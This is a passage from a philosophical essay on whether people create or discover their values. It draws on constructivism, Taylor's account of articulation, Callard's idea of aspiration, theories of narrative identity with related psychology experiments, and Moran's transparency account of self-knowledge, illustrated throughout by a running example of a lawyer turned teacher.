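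Korsgaard answers that people can't opt out. In the passage Erkan quotes from *The Sources of Normativity*, she says that you can question the importance of your humanity, but "you have no option but to say yes", because you can't act without treating something as a reason. Enoch would reply that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to win it. If a guard forced you to play chess for the rest of your life, you could still be indifferent to checkmate. Guyer thinks Korsgaard will eventually have to say that rational agency is objectively valuable, which she was trying to avoid.

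Street can concede much more. She doesn't think there is a reason, independent of every standpoint, to value anything. According to Greif, she allows that a person could stop valuing altogether and would then have no reasons. She thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a value is correct without relying on any other value.

This seems to be a good reply for Humean constructivists. If Ana asks why she should care about what follows from her wish to help struggling pupils, we can answer that she already wants to help them. She doesn't also need to care about being an agent. Enoch's question is harder for Korsgaard to answer, because she wants to derive obligations from agency itself, including for people who don't already care about them.

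### Hidden norms

Street says that her theory assumes nothing about what people should value and relies only on what it is to value something. *Applications in Metaethics* disputes this by comparing judgements about other people with judgements about oneself. Suppose Ana judges that her brother must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way. From Ana's point of view, he has a reason to fly, but he may have no such reason, because she could be wrong about whether he needs to go. Street thinks that if Ana makes the same judgement about *herself*, she really does have a reason to fly. The difference must come from an assumption that people have special authority over their own reasons, which is a normative assumption.

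Conflicts between a person's values seem to require a further value to settle them. In an example from the handout, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She does not know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street gives priority to whichever judgement is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is to her other values. Street denies that this introduces a new value, because the question is about *Beth's* reasons, and Beth's strongest and most central values make up who she is in the relevant sense.

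Greif replies with the example of Joe, a smoker who cares more about his long-term health than about smoking but reasons from his enjoyment of cigarettes. Joe may be valuing badly, but he is still valuing. If so, the rule that stronger values take priority isn't part of what valuing is. The same question arises about Ana's free hours, where her fourth judgement fails because the other three are more central to her. If the debating team were the centre of her life, she might have to revise those three instead.

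The critics seem right that Street relies on at least one norm that she hasn't constructed. This defeats her ambition to explain all norms without assuming any, but an account of personal values doesn't need to be so ambitious. One could hold that a person's most central values settle what matters in that person's life, and that this principle is true whatever anyone thinks. This would be a mixed view of the kind described earlier.

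### How much room there is for mistakes

Greif also argues that Street can't explain as many errors as she claims. In one example, Alex enjoys smoking but also values his health, partly because he has projects he wants to finish in his seventies. Street says he may be underestimating how important his future health is to him. Greif imagines that Alex understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He may be acting against his values, or he may have just changed them. Greif sees no way to tell these apart using the theory, and concludes that Street can't claim that Alex is making a mistake about his values.

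This conclusion is too strong. If Alex goes on planning his projects, hides his cigarettes from his doctor and feels sick with worry whenever he coughs, he probably still values his health. If he drops the projects and stops worrying, his values have probably changed. The evidence will sometimes be unclear, but that doesn't mean there is no difference between the two cases. Greif does show that a constructivist needs a psychological account of what a person's standpoint contains. If a person's latest decision always counted as their deepest value, constructivism would be very close to the view that people create their values by choosing.

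Changes in a person's values over time cause a more serious problem. Greif and Hopster both discuss Gary Jaeger's example of a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who is now horrified by what he used to believe. If nothing in his old standpoint counted against his racism, Street has to say that he had no reason to give it up at the time. Hopster replies that he probably did have one, perhaps in some concern for fairness that he had never applied properly. If he truly had none, Hopster thinks, it would be confused to criticise his former self for not finding one. But the man's regret doesn't seem confused. He thinks what he did was wrong, whether or not he could have worked this out from what he then cared about.

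A mistake about one's values can also change the standard for judging that mistake. Greif imagines someone who wrongly concludes that one of their values doesn't fit the others and abandons it. The remaining values then give that person different reasons. Suppose Ana persuades herself, by bad reasoning, that struggling pupils have no special claim on her, and stops caring about them over the next few years. Coaching the debating team may then fit her values better than it did before. The constructivist can say that Ana was wrong when she reasoned badly, but that she is no longer wrong if nothing else she still cares about counts against the result.

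## Putting a value into words as a way of partly making it

To find out whether coaching the debating team fitted her other values, Ana needed clear judgements about what her free hours were for. People often have only a vague sense that something matters, or that something is wrong with how they are living, and they have to look for words for it. Charles Taylor thinks finding the words can change what they were trying to describe. His essay *Self-interpreting animals* (1985) takes its title from an idea he traces to the German philosophers Dilthey and Heidegger. According to this idea, people's interpretations of themselves are part of what they are, so interpreting a person is never quite like describing a rock.

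### Weak and strong evaluation

Taylor begins with Frankfurt's observation that people have *second-order desires*, or desires about what to desire. The simple weigher from his argument against Sartre uses only *weak evaluation*, which compares wants or fits several of them together. *Strong evaluation* also judges their worth. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, gives the example of a woman at the beach choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream. She doesn't think the flavour she chooses is worthier than the other. If she then sees a child drowning, she may still want to finish her ice cream, but she judges that this desire deserves no weight.

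A good test is to ask whether the person would mind losing the preference. Someone who stops liking vanilla can buy strawberry instead. But she would be horrified to learn that by next year she would no longer care whether children drowned. Meijer quotes an interview in which Taylor asks a similar question about caring whether people are tortured.

Strong evaluation covers more than morality. It also includes judging motives, emotions and whole styles of life to be shallow, refined or undignified. Owen Flanagan objected that, on such a broad definition, a woman convinced of the superiority of her clothes would be a strong evaluator. Meijer replies that this is what Taylor means, which seems right. The woman thinks her style is worth having whether or not anyone wants it, so she is doing more than reporting a taste, even if she is wrong about its worth.

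### How new words change a feeling

Suppose Ana blushes when a colleague overhears her shouting at a pupil. She may be embarrassed, feeling that she has been seen at an awkward moment, or ashamed, feeling that she has behaved in a way beneath her. On Taylor's theory, this sense of the situation is part of the emotion, so one can't fully describe her shame without mentioning it. He calls the significance that a situation has for someone its *import*. In shame the import is *subject-referring*, because it concerns Ana as a person with standards to live up to. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* reports that he thinks nobody can quantify such imports, and that people get at them by putting them into words.

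The words matter because a person's sense of a situation depends on the distinctions they can draw. Richard Moran, an American philosopher who is otherwise critical of Taylor, illustrates this by comparing emotions with medical conditions. Someone who can't tell a heart murmur from heartburn can still have either one. But someone who recognises no difference between shame and embarrassment, and knows only various kinds of discomfort, is a poor candidate for either emotion, because emotions, unlike medical conditions, are themselves ways of understanding the world.

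If Ana learns a new distinction, she may see her situation differently. Since how she sees it is part of what she feels, her feeling changes too, and so does what she is inclined to protect, regret or pursue. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor says that a powerful novel can show a reader an emotion she had not been aware of. He thinks her getting better at noticing the emotion can't be neatly separated from her becoming able to feel it.

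Taylor makes a similar point about whole societies. He cites reports that traditional Japanese villages made decisions by consensus and had no idea of separate parties bargaining for the best terms. Without that idea, the villagers could not have had our practice of bargaining, because it requires people to see themselves as separate parties. The planets, by contrast, move as Newton described whether or not anyone knows his theory. Likewise, Ana could hardly value teaching as a vocation if she had grown up without the idea of a vocation.

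### How an articulation can be wrong

Taylor uses the term *articulation* for putting into words a sense of what matters that was previously unclear. He rejects two simple accounts of it. The first is that words only label feelings people already have. The second is that whatever people think or say about themselves is true. Against the second, he argues that people can't make themselves accept just any description of themselves, and that others can sometimes see that a description someone does accept is self-deceived.

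Scripter (2013) complains in *Moral Articulacy* that Taylor never properly explains articulation, so a comparison may help. If a law bans vehicles from a park and a judge has to decide whether it covers electric scooters, her ruling makes the law more definite. But she can still rule badly, for instance by ignoring the purpose of the ban or how earlier judges applied it to bicycles. In the same way, an articulation can make someone's sense of what matters more definite and still fit it well or badly.

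Blattberg (2007), in *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*, thinks Taylor doesn't distinguish interpretation sharply enough from artistic creation. An artist can follow an inspiration without being able to say why, but an interpreter has to be faithful to something and may not "make stuff up". Blattberg therefore prefers to say that interpretation makes meaning *evolve*. This correction is useful because it explains why Ana's search for words feels like trying to get something right even though she arrives at something new.

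Taylor adds that an error about oneself usually involves some repression or self-delusion and is rarely just a lack of information, so correcting it changes the person. An accurate account of someone can therefore become out of date when she accepts it. If a friend tells Ana that she avoids her most difficult pupils because she fears failing, and Ana sees that this is true, she may stop avoiding them.

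### From guilt to resentment

Suppose Ana spends every Sunday with her mother, who paid for her law degree and was dismayed when Ana left the firm. Ana feels bad each time she drives home, and she calls the feeling guilt. Calling it guilt implies that she has wronged somebody, so she looks for what she has done, decides she has been neglecting her mother, and starts staying for supper.

It doesn't help, and some details are odd. She feels worst after the visits when she has been most attentive. The feeling often begins on Saturday, before she could have neglected anyone, and it sharpens when her mother mentions a former colleague who has become a partner.

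A friend tells Ana that she sounds angry. Ana denies it but keeps thinking about it, and eventually tries calling the feeling resentment. Calling it resentment implies that her *mother* has done something wrong, by treating the degree as a loan that Ana must repay with a career. This explains why the talk of partnerships stings, and why being attentive makes things worse, since every visit feels like another instalment.

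Once Ana believes this, she wants to object to something instead of making amends, and she is slightly ashamed of resenting a woman who was generous to her. What she cares about also begins to change. She used to say that being a dutiful daughter mattered a lot to her. Now she thinks that it mattered largely because she felt indebted, and that she would like her mother to know her as a teacher. She visits every other Sunday and talks about the school.

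Ana could still be fooling herself, because it is more comfortable to call her feeling resentment and blame her mother. She can check whether she has to ignore anything to keep believing that description. She can also talk to her mother, who may convince Ana that she never wanted repayment and was only worried about Ana's pension. The resentment would then have been undeserved, but it could still be what Ana felt.

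### Moran's criticism

One could ask whether Ana resented her mother all along. In a passage Moran quotes, Taylor writes that when he comes to see his guilt as false, the emotion itself is different. He infers that an emotion is not a "fully independent object" for a description to match. Moran replies in *Making Up Your Mind*, a 1988 paper that later became a chapter of his book *Authority and Estrangement*.

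Moran points out that verbs such as "describe" and "interpret" are ambiguous. As an exercise, someone can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt without changing her mind about who painted it. Describing one's own feelings in this noncommittal way doesn't change them. When Taylor talks about *coming to see* that his guilt was false, he must mean coming to believe it, and people can't do that at will. Moran concludes that a new description of an emotion is "powerless to alter it unless I believe the description". So Ana doesn't become generous by calling herself generous in a job application. Even sincerely believing it wouldn't make her generous, since she might believe it and still never lend anyone anything.

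Because emotions are about things, beliefs affect most of them, though not recalcitrant ones like Fiona's fear of frogs. A toothache, by contrast, continues whatever the person believes. On Moran's view, then, Ana's later belief has led her to feel something else instead, without changing what she felt before.

Moran allows a few cases in which believing a description makes it true. If Ana believes she is ambivalent about her job, she has at least one doubt about it, and so she is at least slightly ambivalent. If a husband sees his marriage as a failure, then to that extent it is one. But this happens only with unfavorable descriptions. Nobody becomes wholehearted by believing they are, because wholeheartedness requires having no doubts, including unnoticed ones.

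Taylor can accept most of this. He never thought that people could change their feelings just by renaming them, as Moran acknowledges. His best reply is to agree that belief is what changes the feeling, and then ask what the belief is about. If Ana's feeling on those Sundays was already definite, she either identified it correctly or she didn't. But it may have been a mixture of anger, indebtedness and affection that was not yet clearly guilt or resentment, much as someone's preferences may have a gap that they could fill in more than one way. In that case, her belief that her mother treated the degree as a loan made the feeling more definite. She could not have believed or disbelieved this before she found the words for it.

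Moran also allows for such cases. He notes that "I don't know how I feel about that" sometimes means "I don't know what to feel about it". A person in this position has to make up her mind, and she does so largely by thinking about what happened rather than inspecting her feelings, an idea Moran later developed into a theory of self-knowledge. The two philosophers still disagree mainly about how often feelings are indefinite in this way, and neither's argument settles that question.

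### Whether the effect is constitutive or causal

Much of what happened to Ana was causal. Her new belief led her to remember different things, visit less often and talk more frankly, which over some months changed what she felt and cared about. The process could have failed at any point.

But part of the effect is constitutive, meaning that a person's interpretation of his own state can change that state by being part of it, even if the interpretation is false. Moran imagines two people grateful to the same benefactor. One thinks his gratitude is simple, while the other, who is more cynical, thinks his is full of hidden resentment. Even if the cynic is wrong, the two differ in their overall attitude to the benefactor, because how each regards his gratitude is part of that attitude. Similarly, a man who thinks his pride is sinful also thinks that the wealth he is proud of is unworthy. Even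 if there is no such thing as sin, his pride differs from that of a man who is untroubled by it.

This matters more for values than for most emotions. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes believing that it is worthwhile and treating facts about it as reasons. Suppose Ana has always said that she cares about her pupils' success, but after trying to explain this to a trainee, she comes to believe that what matters is whether they can think for themselves. She then stops treating good exam results as much of a reason for anything. This shift is already part of a change in her values, not just a cause of one. The change is incomplete because she may still feel pleased when the results arrive each August. Putting a value into words can therefore partly make it, provided that the person believes the words and reasons accordingly, but her emotions have to change later through ordinary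 causes.

### Standards that nobody chose

So far this concerns Ana's attitude, not the worth of what she values. Taylor's position on worth is harder to determine, and Meijer shows that his emphasis changed over several decades. In the essays he collected in 1985, Taylor treats strong evaluation as a feature of human agents, who can't be fully themselves without distinguishing what is worthy from what isn't. Someone who thinks people create all value could accept this, because it is a claim about people.

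In *Sources of the Self* (1989), however, Taylor says that the standards people use in strong evaluation "stand independent" of their desires, inclinations and choices. By 2011 he was writing that strong evaluations are meant to track some reality and can be criticised for getting it wrong. He came to regret the word "evaluation" because it suggests that people produce values by evaluating.

Meijer treats these as different layers of one project, but they are in tension. If Ana's words help make what matters to her, it is hard to see how the standard for judging those words could be wholly independent of her. The obvious solution is that articulation shapes her attitude but does not change the worth of teaching. This reading is coherent, and it explains how an articulation could be distorted in a way her other attitudes would never reveal. But it implies that articulation creates only *valuing*,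 and that Taylor holds a detection view about worth.

The philosopher Paul Johnston doubts that strong evaluation needs independent standards. Someone who wants to be famous can use that goal to judge her other desires, and condemn her wish for a lazy afternoon, while admitting that fame is something she happens to want. Meijer answers that people can't make sense of their own lives in this way, because they experience some goals as having a claim on them regardless of what they want. Many people do have this experience, which counts against a theory that describes them as only weighing preferences. It is much weaker evidence that independent standards exist, since a projectivist would expect people to have the same experience.

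Taylor sees the difficulty. He thinks modern natural science describes a universe in which nothing is "higher" than anything else, and he has not explained where the independent standards fit in. Meijer says Taylor's ontology, his account of what exists, is "full of gaps" and his suggestion of a richer one is more a question than a statement. The earlier claim about agency and the account of how Ana came to understand her Sundays don't depend on filling those gaps.

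### Learning a value one can't yet state

Ana could put her resentment into words because she already felt something. It is harder to explain how she could set out to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values a person already holds, she is only working out the implications of who she was. If it doesn't, the value may be new, but the change is something that happens to her, not something she does.

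Callard argues that people can't escape this dilemma by endorsing a new value, because they can only endorse things on the basis of what they already value. Reasoning about coherence doesn't help either. A feminist might conclude that, given her other values, she ought to care about a kind of political activism that doesn't interest her. She has then changed her mind about what she *ought* to value, but she still doesn't care about the activism. Training oneself isn't enough. Someone who joins a gym for her health may come to enjoy exercise, but she does so in the service of a value she had from the start.

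Both of these approaches give authority to the earlier self, whose values determine what the later self should be like. Callard reverses this. She calls the process of trying to acquire a new value *aspiration*, and thinks the aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become. In her first year at the school, Ana might sit in on an older colleague's lessons and try to be interested in why one pupil keeps making the same mistake with fractions. Ana can give some reason for this, such as her admiration for the colleague, but she suspects there is more to it. Callard calls a reason of this kind *proleptic*. Ana can appreciate one side of it now, but she will fully understand the other only once she has become the teacher she is trying to be.

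Callard argues that this doesn't require the future to cause the past, because Ana's efforts can have ordinary causes, including her present desires and her hazy picture of a good teacher. Her later self is only the standard by which those efforts succeed or fail. Ana therefore creates herself, in the sense that she comes to value teaching through her own work, but she learns the value, with many mistakes, rather than inventing it.

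The later self may not deserve this authority. Suppose Ana had stayed at the law firm and worked just as hard at caring about which partners had the largest offices. She might eventually have looked back on her younger self as naive, as the experienced teacher does. The later self's approval therefore can't show that she has learned something. According to 18Forty's *How to Change Ourselves and Our Lives*, which discusses an interview with Callard, trying to value something counts as aspiration only if it really is valuable. This condition would exclude Ana's concern with offices, but it relies on a standard of worth outside both selves, of the kind that Taylor came to defend and had trouble placing in the natural world.

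In her first year, Ana can't yet apply that standard with any confidence, because she doesn't fully grasp the value. She has only two partial checks: whether she notices more about the children than she did in September, and whether she can explain to a sceptical friend from the firm, in words the friend understands, why the pupil's mistake with fractions is interesting.

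## Life stories and the values they form

If Ana's friend from the firm asks why she gave up law to puzzle over fractions, she will probably answer by telling him how she came to the school. Several philosophers and psychologists think that telling such stories helps to form a person's values as well as describe them. Articulating a value means putting into words something that matters to Ana now, whereas telling a life story connects it with what happened years ago and what she expects to do next.

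Suppose that after ten years at the school Ana could truthfully tell either of two stories. In the first, she taught a neighbour's boy to read when she was sixteen, went into law to please her mother, and was restless until she got back to teaching. In the second, she has always taken up something difficult, become good at it and moved on, first with the violin, then with law and now with teaching. She selects different events for each story and explains leaving law differently, in the first because it had never suited her and in the second because she had mastered it. The stories also differ on which later choices would be in character. If a museum offered Ana a job, accepting it would be a betrayal in the first story and the natural next step in the second.

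If Ana believes the first story, she will see the offer as a temptation and her pupils' needs as a reason to refuse it. As with articulation, believing the story can therefore be part of what her valuing consists in. Camp, in *Stories and Selves*, writes that stories help people grasp how past events fit together and also offer templates for future action. But Camp also notes that an event's meaning in a story depends on what it contributes to the ending, and Ana hasn't reached hers. If she takes the museum job and loves it for thirty years, her time in the classroom may look like preparation. The story she tells now can therefore guide her without settling what her teaching will have meant.

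### Schechtman's two constraints

The American philosopher Marya Schechtman argued in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people make themselves persons by forming autobiographical narratives. In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, she rejects the apparent implication that people are whoever they say they are, because people often deceive themselves. They forget their failures, exaggerate their triumphs or see themselves as victims in everything that happens to them.

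Her book therefore places two constraints on the stories that can make someone who they are. Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) explain and criticise these constraints in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*. Under the *articulation constraint*, a person must be able to explain, at least on particular points, why she acts, believes and feels as she does, though she needn't ever have told her whole life story. Under the *reality constraint*, the story must fit the facts. It can't rest on delusions or gross errors, and she can't hold on to it regardless of the evidence against it. If Ana's old diary showed that she had hated teaching the neighbour's boy, that would count against her first story.

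Mackenzie and Poltera test the reality constraint on the memoir of Elyn Saks, a professor who has schizophrenia. When she was ill, Saks believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. That belief can't make her a murderer, but Mackenzie and Poltera add that the fact that she has such delusions belongs in her story, and that she could see herself accurately only after she accepted her illness.

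The articulation constraint is harder to defend. Schechtman describes a man whose behaviour shows a hostility towards his brother that he doesn't notice. She thinks the attitudes he can explain are more fully part of his identity than this hostility is. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that the hostility may be central to who he is, but that he lacks autonomy because he can't reflect on an emotion he doesn't know he has. They seem right, and the same is true of values. Rafael valued football before he could have told anyone so. Being able to tell a story about a value helps people question it, but they can have the value without that ability.

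Both of Ana's stories satisfy both constraints, so she has some freedom. But the constraints don't explain how telling one story instead of the other could make it the one she is living.

### Acting so that the story comes true

In "The Self as Narrator" (2005, reprinted in *Self to Self*), David Velleman proposes that people tend to act out what they say about themselves. He starts from Daniel Dennett's view that the self is a fictional character. Dennett imagines a robot that produces a running story about someone called Gilbert. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes somebody hitting Gilbert with a bat. Velleman points out that a more sophisticated robot could also match its behaviour to its story. It could announce "I'm going into the closet" and then go in, partly because it had said so.

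Suppose one of the robot's programs is directing it to the supply closet for batteries and another to the library for a book. A third program keeps its story and its movements consistent. This third program is too weak to override an urgent need for batteries, but it can determine where the robot goes when the other two are evenly matched. If the robot then announces that it is going to the library, it goes there. It selects the announcement that best continues its story so far, given what its other programs are doing. Velleman thinks this amounts to deciding for a reason, and that people do the same with their motives. Someone pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and leaves because she has said it. Velleman concludes that people's accounts of themselves can be "both fictive and true", because people invent a role and make it real by playing it.

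As evidence, Velleman cites a study of voting by Greenwald and colleagues (1987). When people were asked about the next election, the share who predicted that they would vote was far higher than the usual turnout. Those who made this prediction then voted at a higher rate than average, and he infers that many of them voted *because* they had predicted it.

If Ana is undecided about the museum and tells a colleague "I don't walk out on a class halfway through", she becomes a little more likely to stay. Another year of teaching may then deepen her attachment to it. This is causal creation. But if she is desperate to leave, saying the sentence won't keep her there, and it will turn out to be false. Causal creation also doesn't require a life story. Velleman thinks people tell many small, unconnected stories, about a meal or a phone call, that never become part of a larger one.

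Acting in character isn't enough to make something a value, either. Velleman discusses the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who suggested that some intelligent students keep misspelling words because they think of themselves as poor spellers. According to Lecky, they misspell for the same reason they refuse to steal, to stay consistent with their self-image. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated but hopes he was partly right. Even if he was, a student who misspells words to fit his self-image doesn't *value* bad spelling, and may well hate it. To form a value, Ana has to think that the part she is playing is worth playing.

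### Stories guided by the good

Anthony Rudd, one of Kierkegaard's defenders against MacIntyre, agrees in *Self, Value, and Narrative* (2012) that people shape themselves and that they do so in narrative terms. But he argues that this would be arbitrary unless a sense of the good guided them in endorsing some of their desires and repudiating others. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that Frankfurt is right to stress unconditional commitment, but that people can achieve a unified self only by committing themselves to pursuits with real, intrinsic value.

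On this view, Ana doesn't make teaching worthwhile, but she can organize her life around it. The view is attractive because the story she tells and lives by can settle which of several worthwhile pursuits is hers. She could still be wrong, and the coherence of her story wouldn't reveal the mistake. She would have been wrong in this way if she had built her life around the size of the partners' offices.

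Like Taylor, Rudd has to explain what this independent good is. It is also unclear why shaping oneself has to involve a story. A review of the collection *Narrative Identity and the Kierkegaardian Self*, also in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that Rudd follows MacIntyre in treating narrative unity as an ethical ideal. The reviewer objects that the passages Rudd quotes from *Either/Or* support only the need for continuity and a consistent orientation to the good. Someone could apparently have both without thinking of their life as a narrative.

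### People who don't live as narrators

Galen Strawson, whose dilemma about self-creation Callard adapts, reports that he is such a person. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he says he has no sense of his life as a story and little interest in what he has made of it. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up to meet him, but he doesn't feel that this happened to the self he is now. He calls people like this *Episodic*. *Diachronic* people naturally think of themselves as something that was there in the past and will be there in the future. Strawson suspects the difference is largely genetic. He denies both that everyone experiences life as a story and that everyone should.

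One of Strawson's examples is the essayist Montaigne, who complained of a terrible memory but thought he was better at friendship than at anything else. Strawson compares ethical development to music, where past practice shapes how someone plays even if they never recall practicing. If he is right about Montaigne, people can have deep values and deepen them further without telling a story about them, so life stories form at most some of the values of some people.

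Mackenzie and Poltera think that Saks's memoir shows what a truly episodic life would be like. During her first breakdown, time became a series of random moments, and she lost the "center" from which she made sense of them. But her sights, sounds and thoughts also stopped fitting together even within a single moment, whereas Strawson describes himself as having a definite personality and a perfectly good grasp of it. The comparison shows that people need some integration, but not that they need a story.

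Another reply, *Spectator to One's Own Life* (2024), objects that Strawson's argument rests mainly on his report of his own experience, and that the life he describes would lack the capacity for integrity. The first point is fair, but it applies equally to people who report living as narrators. On integrity, Mackenzie and Poltera describe a distinction that Schechtman drew in 2007. To be a *person*, someone has to recognise that past actions affect their present rights and responsibilities, but they don't need to feel emotionally connected to whoever performed those actions. Ana must still keep her old clients' secrets even if the lawyer who advised them now seems like a stranger to her.

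Strawson also objects that telling and retelling the past changes it. People smooth and embellish their stories, and he cites research suggesting that every conscious recall alters the memory. The more you narrate yourself, he argues, "the further you are likely to move away from accurate self-understanding". But he doesn't think this has to happen. Good historians select facts without distorting them, and he allows that a person telling their own story can "detect—not invent" patterns in their life. Mackenzie and Poltera add that nobody can access the past without interpreting it, but that this doesn't make accurate and false memories indistinguishable.

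A story can also be broadly accurate even if some details are wrong. Strawson mentions John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Tapes later showed that Dean had been wrong about what people said in particular conversations but impressively accurate about the positions they took.

Retelling a story can help create a value while distorting the evidence of when that value began. Suppose Ana gave the neighbour's boy two reading lessons, and after years of retelling she remembers a whole summer of them. Her story is now false, but retelling it may have strengthened her attachment to teaching, and that attachment is real. She can't, however, use the remembered summer as evidence that she valued teaching all along.

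### What happens when people retell their lives

Psychologists study these stories as *narrative identity*, the internal, evolving story that a person constructs to give their life purpose and unity. The American psychologist Dan McAdams has been a leading figure in this field. *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (Rogers, Chicas and colleagues, 2023), which McAdams co-wrote, says that people borrow many of their plots from their culture. Some adults with a strong commitment to helping future generations tell stories of growth and *redemption*, in which good comes out of bad. Depressed or traumatised people more often describe stagnation or decline. These patterns don't show whether the stories affect people's lives or whether people whose lives are going well have better stories to tell.

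Jonathan Adler addressed the question of order in *Living into the story* (2012). He asked 47 adults to write a personal narrative and complete a measure of mental health before they began psychotherapy and after every session, for 12 assessments in total. Researchers coded the nearly 600 narratives for *agency* (roughly, how far the writers were in charge of their lives) and *coherence*. Agency increased over the course of therapy, but coherence did not. People whose agency increased also tended to improve in mental health, and the change in agency came before the improvement.

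Adler's results suggest that people may begin to describe themselves as more in control before they feel better. But this order doesn't prove that the new story caused the improvement, because a good relationship with a therapist could have affected the writing quickly and the symptoms more slowly. A later case study, *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment of avoidant personality disorder*, points out that the participants were writing about their current therapy sessions, not their whole lives. That may be why their writing didn't become more coherent, so the lack of change is weak evidence against philosophers who stress the unity of a life.

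Rogers and colleagues ran experiments, which can test causation more directly. They reduced the classic hero's journey to seven elements: a protagonist, a change of setting or new experience, a quest, allies, a challenge, a personal transformation and a legacy. Participants in the retelling group answered a question about each element in their own lives, then described how they might see themselves as a hero on an epic journey. The control group wrote about neutral topics, such as two noticeable items in their homes.

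In one experiment with 381 people, those who retold their life stories then rated their lives as more meaningful than the control group did, averaging 5.14 compared with 4.83. They also scored higher on a measure of flourishing. Both effects were small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. In Scientific American, the researchers count six retelling studies with more than 1,700 participants in total.

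Another experiment, with 449 people, tested whether the plot mattered. One group did the full retelling and gave an average rating for meaning of 5.73. A second group answered the questions about the seven elements in random order, with no mention of heroes, and averaged 5.46. A third described episodes in which they were heroic, without those questions, and averaged 5.49. The control group averaged 5.20. The questions and the heroic framing each raised ratings overall, but the full retelling did not do significantly better than either alone. So participants may have benefited mainly from thinking about their friends, struggles and achievements, rather than from arranging them into a story.

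A third experiment is more directly relevant to the difference between finding and making. After the writing task, 275 people copied out strings of letters that followed a hidden rule, then looked at 30 new strings and picked those that seemed to follow it. The retelling group saw the pattern in more strings than the control group (12.33 on average, compared with 11.07) but was no more accurate. Rogers and colleagues reply that events in real life seldom have a true meaning to detect. A realist like Rudd would reject that assumption, and letter strings are very different from life stories. Still, the result gives Ana a reason not to treat a sudden sense that everything fits together as evidence that she has found something.

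None of these experiments shows that retelling changed anyone's values. The retelling exercise begins by asking people to think about their "core values", but the researchers measured outcomes such as meaning, flourishing and resilience. Someone could finish it finding their life more meaningful but still care about the same things as before. Fournier, Dong and colleagues (2022) did measure values directly in *Components and Correlates of Personality Coherence in Action, Agency, and Authorship*, a study of 446 adults in midlife. One of their measures was how consistent people's interpersonal values were with their traits and behaviour. This can show how well someone's values fit the rest of their personality, but not whether telling a story formed those values.

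A direct test would need people like Ana, who could truthfully tell more than one story about their lives. Researchers could measure what participants valued, ask half of them to tell one story and half the other, and measure their values again some months later. They would also need to watch what people gave up time or money for, since people sometimes make up reasons that fit what they have just said or done. If those who told the first story were more likely to turn down the museum, and still cared more about teaching a year later, the story would have helped form the value.

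## Do people know their values by deciding or by observing themselves?

Researchers who ran that test would have to find out what their participants valued. The obvious way is to ask them, which works only if people know what they value. Tom, a partner at Ana's old law firm, has thought hard about his life and sincerely concluded that his family matters far more than his work. But he leaves home before his children wake up, gets back after they have gone to bed, spends family holidays thinking about cases, and was happier about winning a big case than about his daughter getting into the school orchestra. In *Self-Ignorance*, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel admits to much the same pattern and says that his wife rightly scolds him for it.

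If people create their values by deciding what to value, Tom should know what he values, because he has decided. If his values existed before he decided, he should look at the evidence, most of which suggests that he puts work first.

### Answering by looking outwards

If you ask someone whether they think there will be a third world war, they think about armies and governments rather than examining their own mind, just as they would if you asked whether there *will* be one. The British philosopher Gareth Evans made this observation in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Philosophers call the idea *transparency*, because the person looks through the question about their belief to what the belief is about. Applied to values, it means that a person answers "Do I value teaching?" by considering whether teaching is worth valuing.

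Moran built a theory of self-knowledge on this idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Krista Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) explains it with the fear of unemployment. People who wonder whether they fear unemployment could ask a *theoretical* question about what state they are in, and look for signs such as lost sleep. But a rational person usually asks the *deliberative* question of whether unemployment is something to be feared. They weigh the reasons, make up their mind, and thereby know their attitude. Moran claims that to know an attitude in the ordinary way, people must be able to *avow* it, or declare it on the strength of their reasons for it. He doesn't claim that they arrive at every attitude by deliberating.

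On this theory, Ana has *first-person authority* about her values because it is up to her to settle what they are, not because she has a better view of her mind than anyone else. Similarly, a diner who tells the waiter that she'll have the soup is deciding what to eat, not predicting it, so it would be odd for him to reply that, judging by her past orders, she prefers the salad.

Moran's theory sounds like a creation view, but it is one only about attitudes, so a realist about worth could accept it.

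### Learning a value from someone else

Moran allows that people can learn about their attitudes in other ways. In Lawlor's example, someone accepts a therapist's word that they want revenge, though they see no reason to want it. Moran thinks this person is *alienated* from the desire. He imagines a woman who learns from someone else that she feels betrayed, and doesn't doubt it. He thinks the information "may as well be about some other person" unless she can endorse or reject the feeling and doing so affects what she feels. A more reliable therapist wouldn't help, because even perfectly accurate information about an attitude is not a commitment to it.

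Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop, could look at his record and conclude that he will probably bet again tonight. The forecast may be excellent, but if he only predicts, he is treating something he still has to decide as a settled fact about himself. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran reports that two critics, Heal and Reginster, asked what is wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself and whether it must involve evading responsibility. It need not, because a gambler who knows his record can decide to take a route home that avoids the casino, which he might walk right past if he trusted his resolution completely.

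Lawlor replies to Moran that people can know what they want without endorsing it. Learning about an attitude from evidence also probably doesn't cause the alienation. Suppose Ana's bank statements show that she kept paying to have her piano tuned in a year when she could barely afford it, and she infers that music matters to her more than she had thought. She would be alienated from this attitude only if she then thought about music and couldn't see why it should matter to her.

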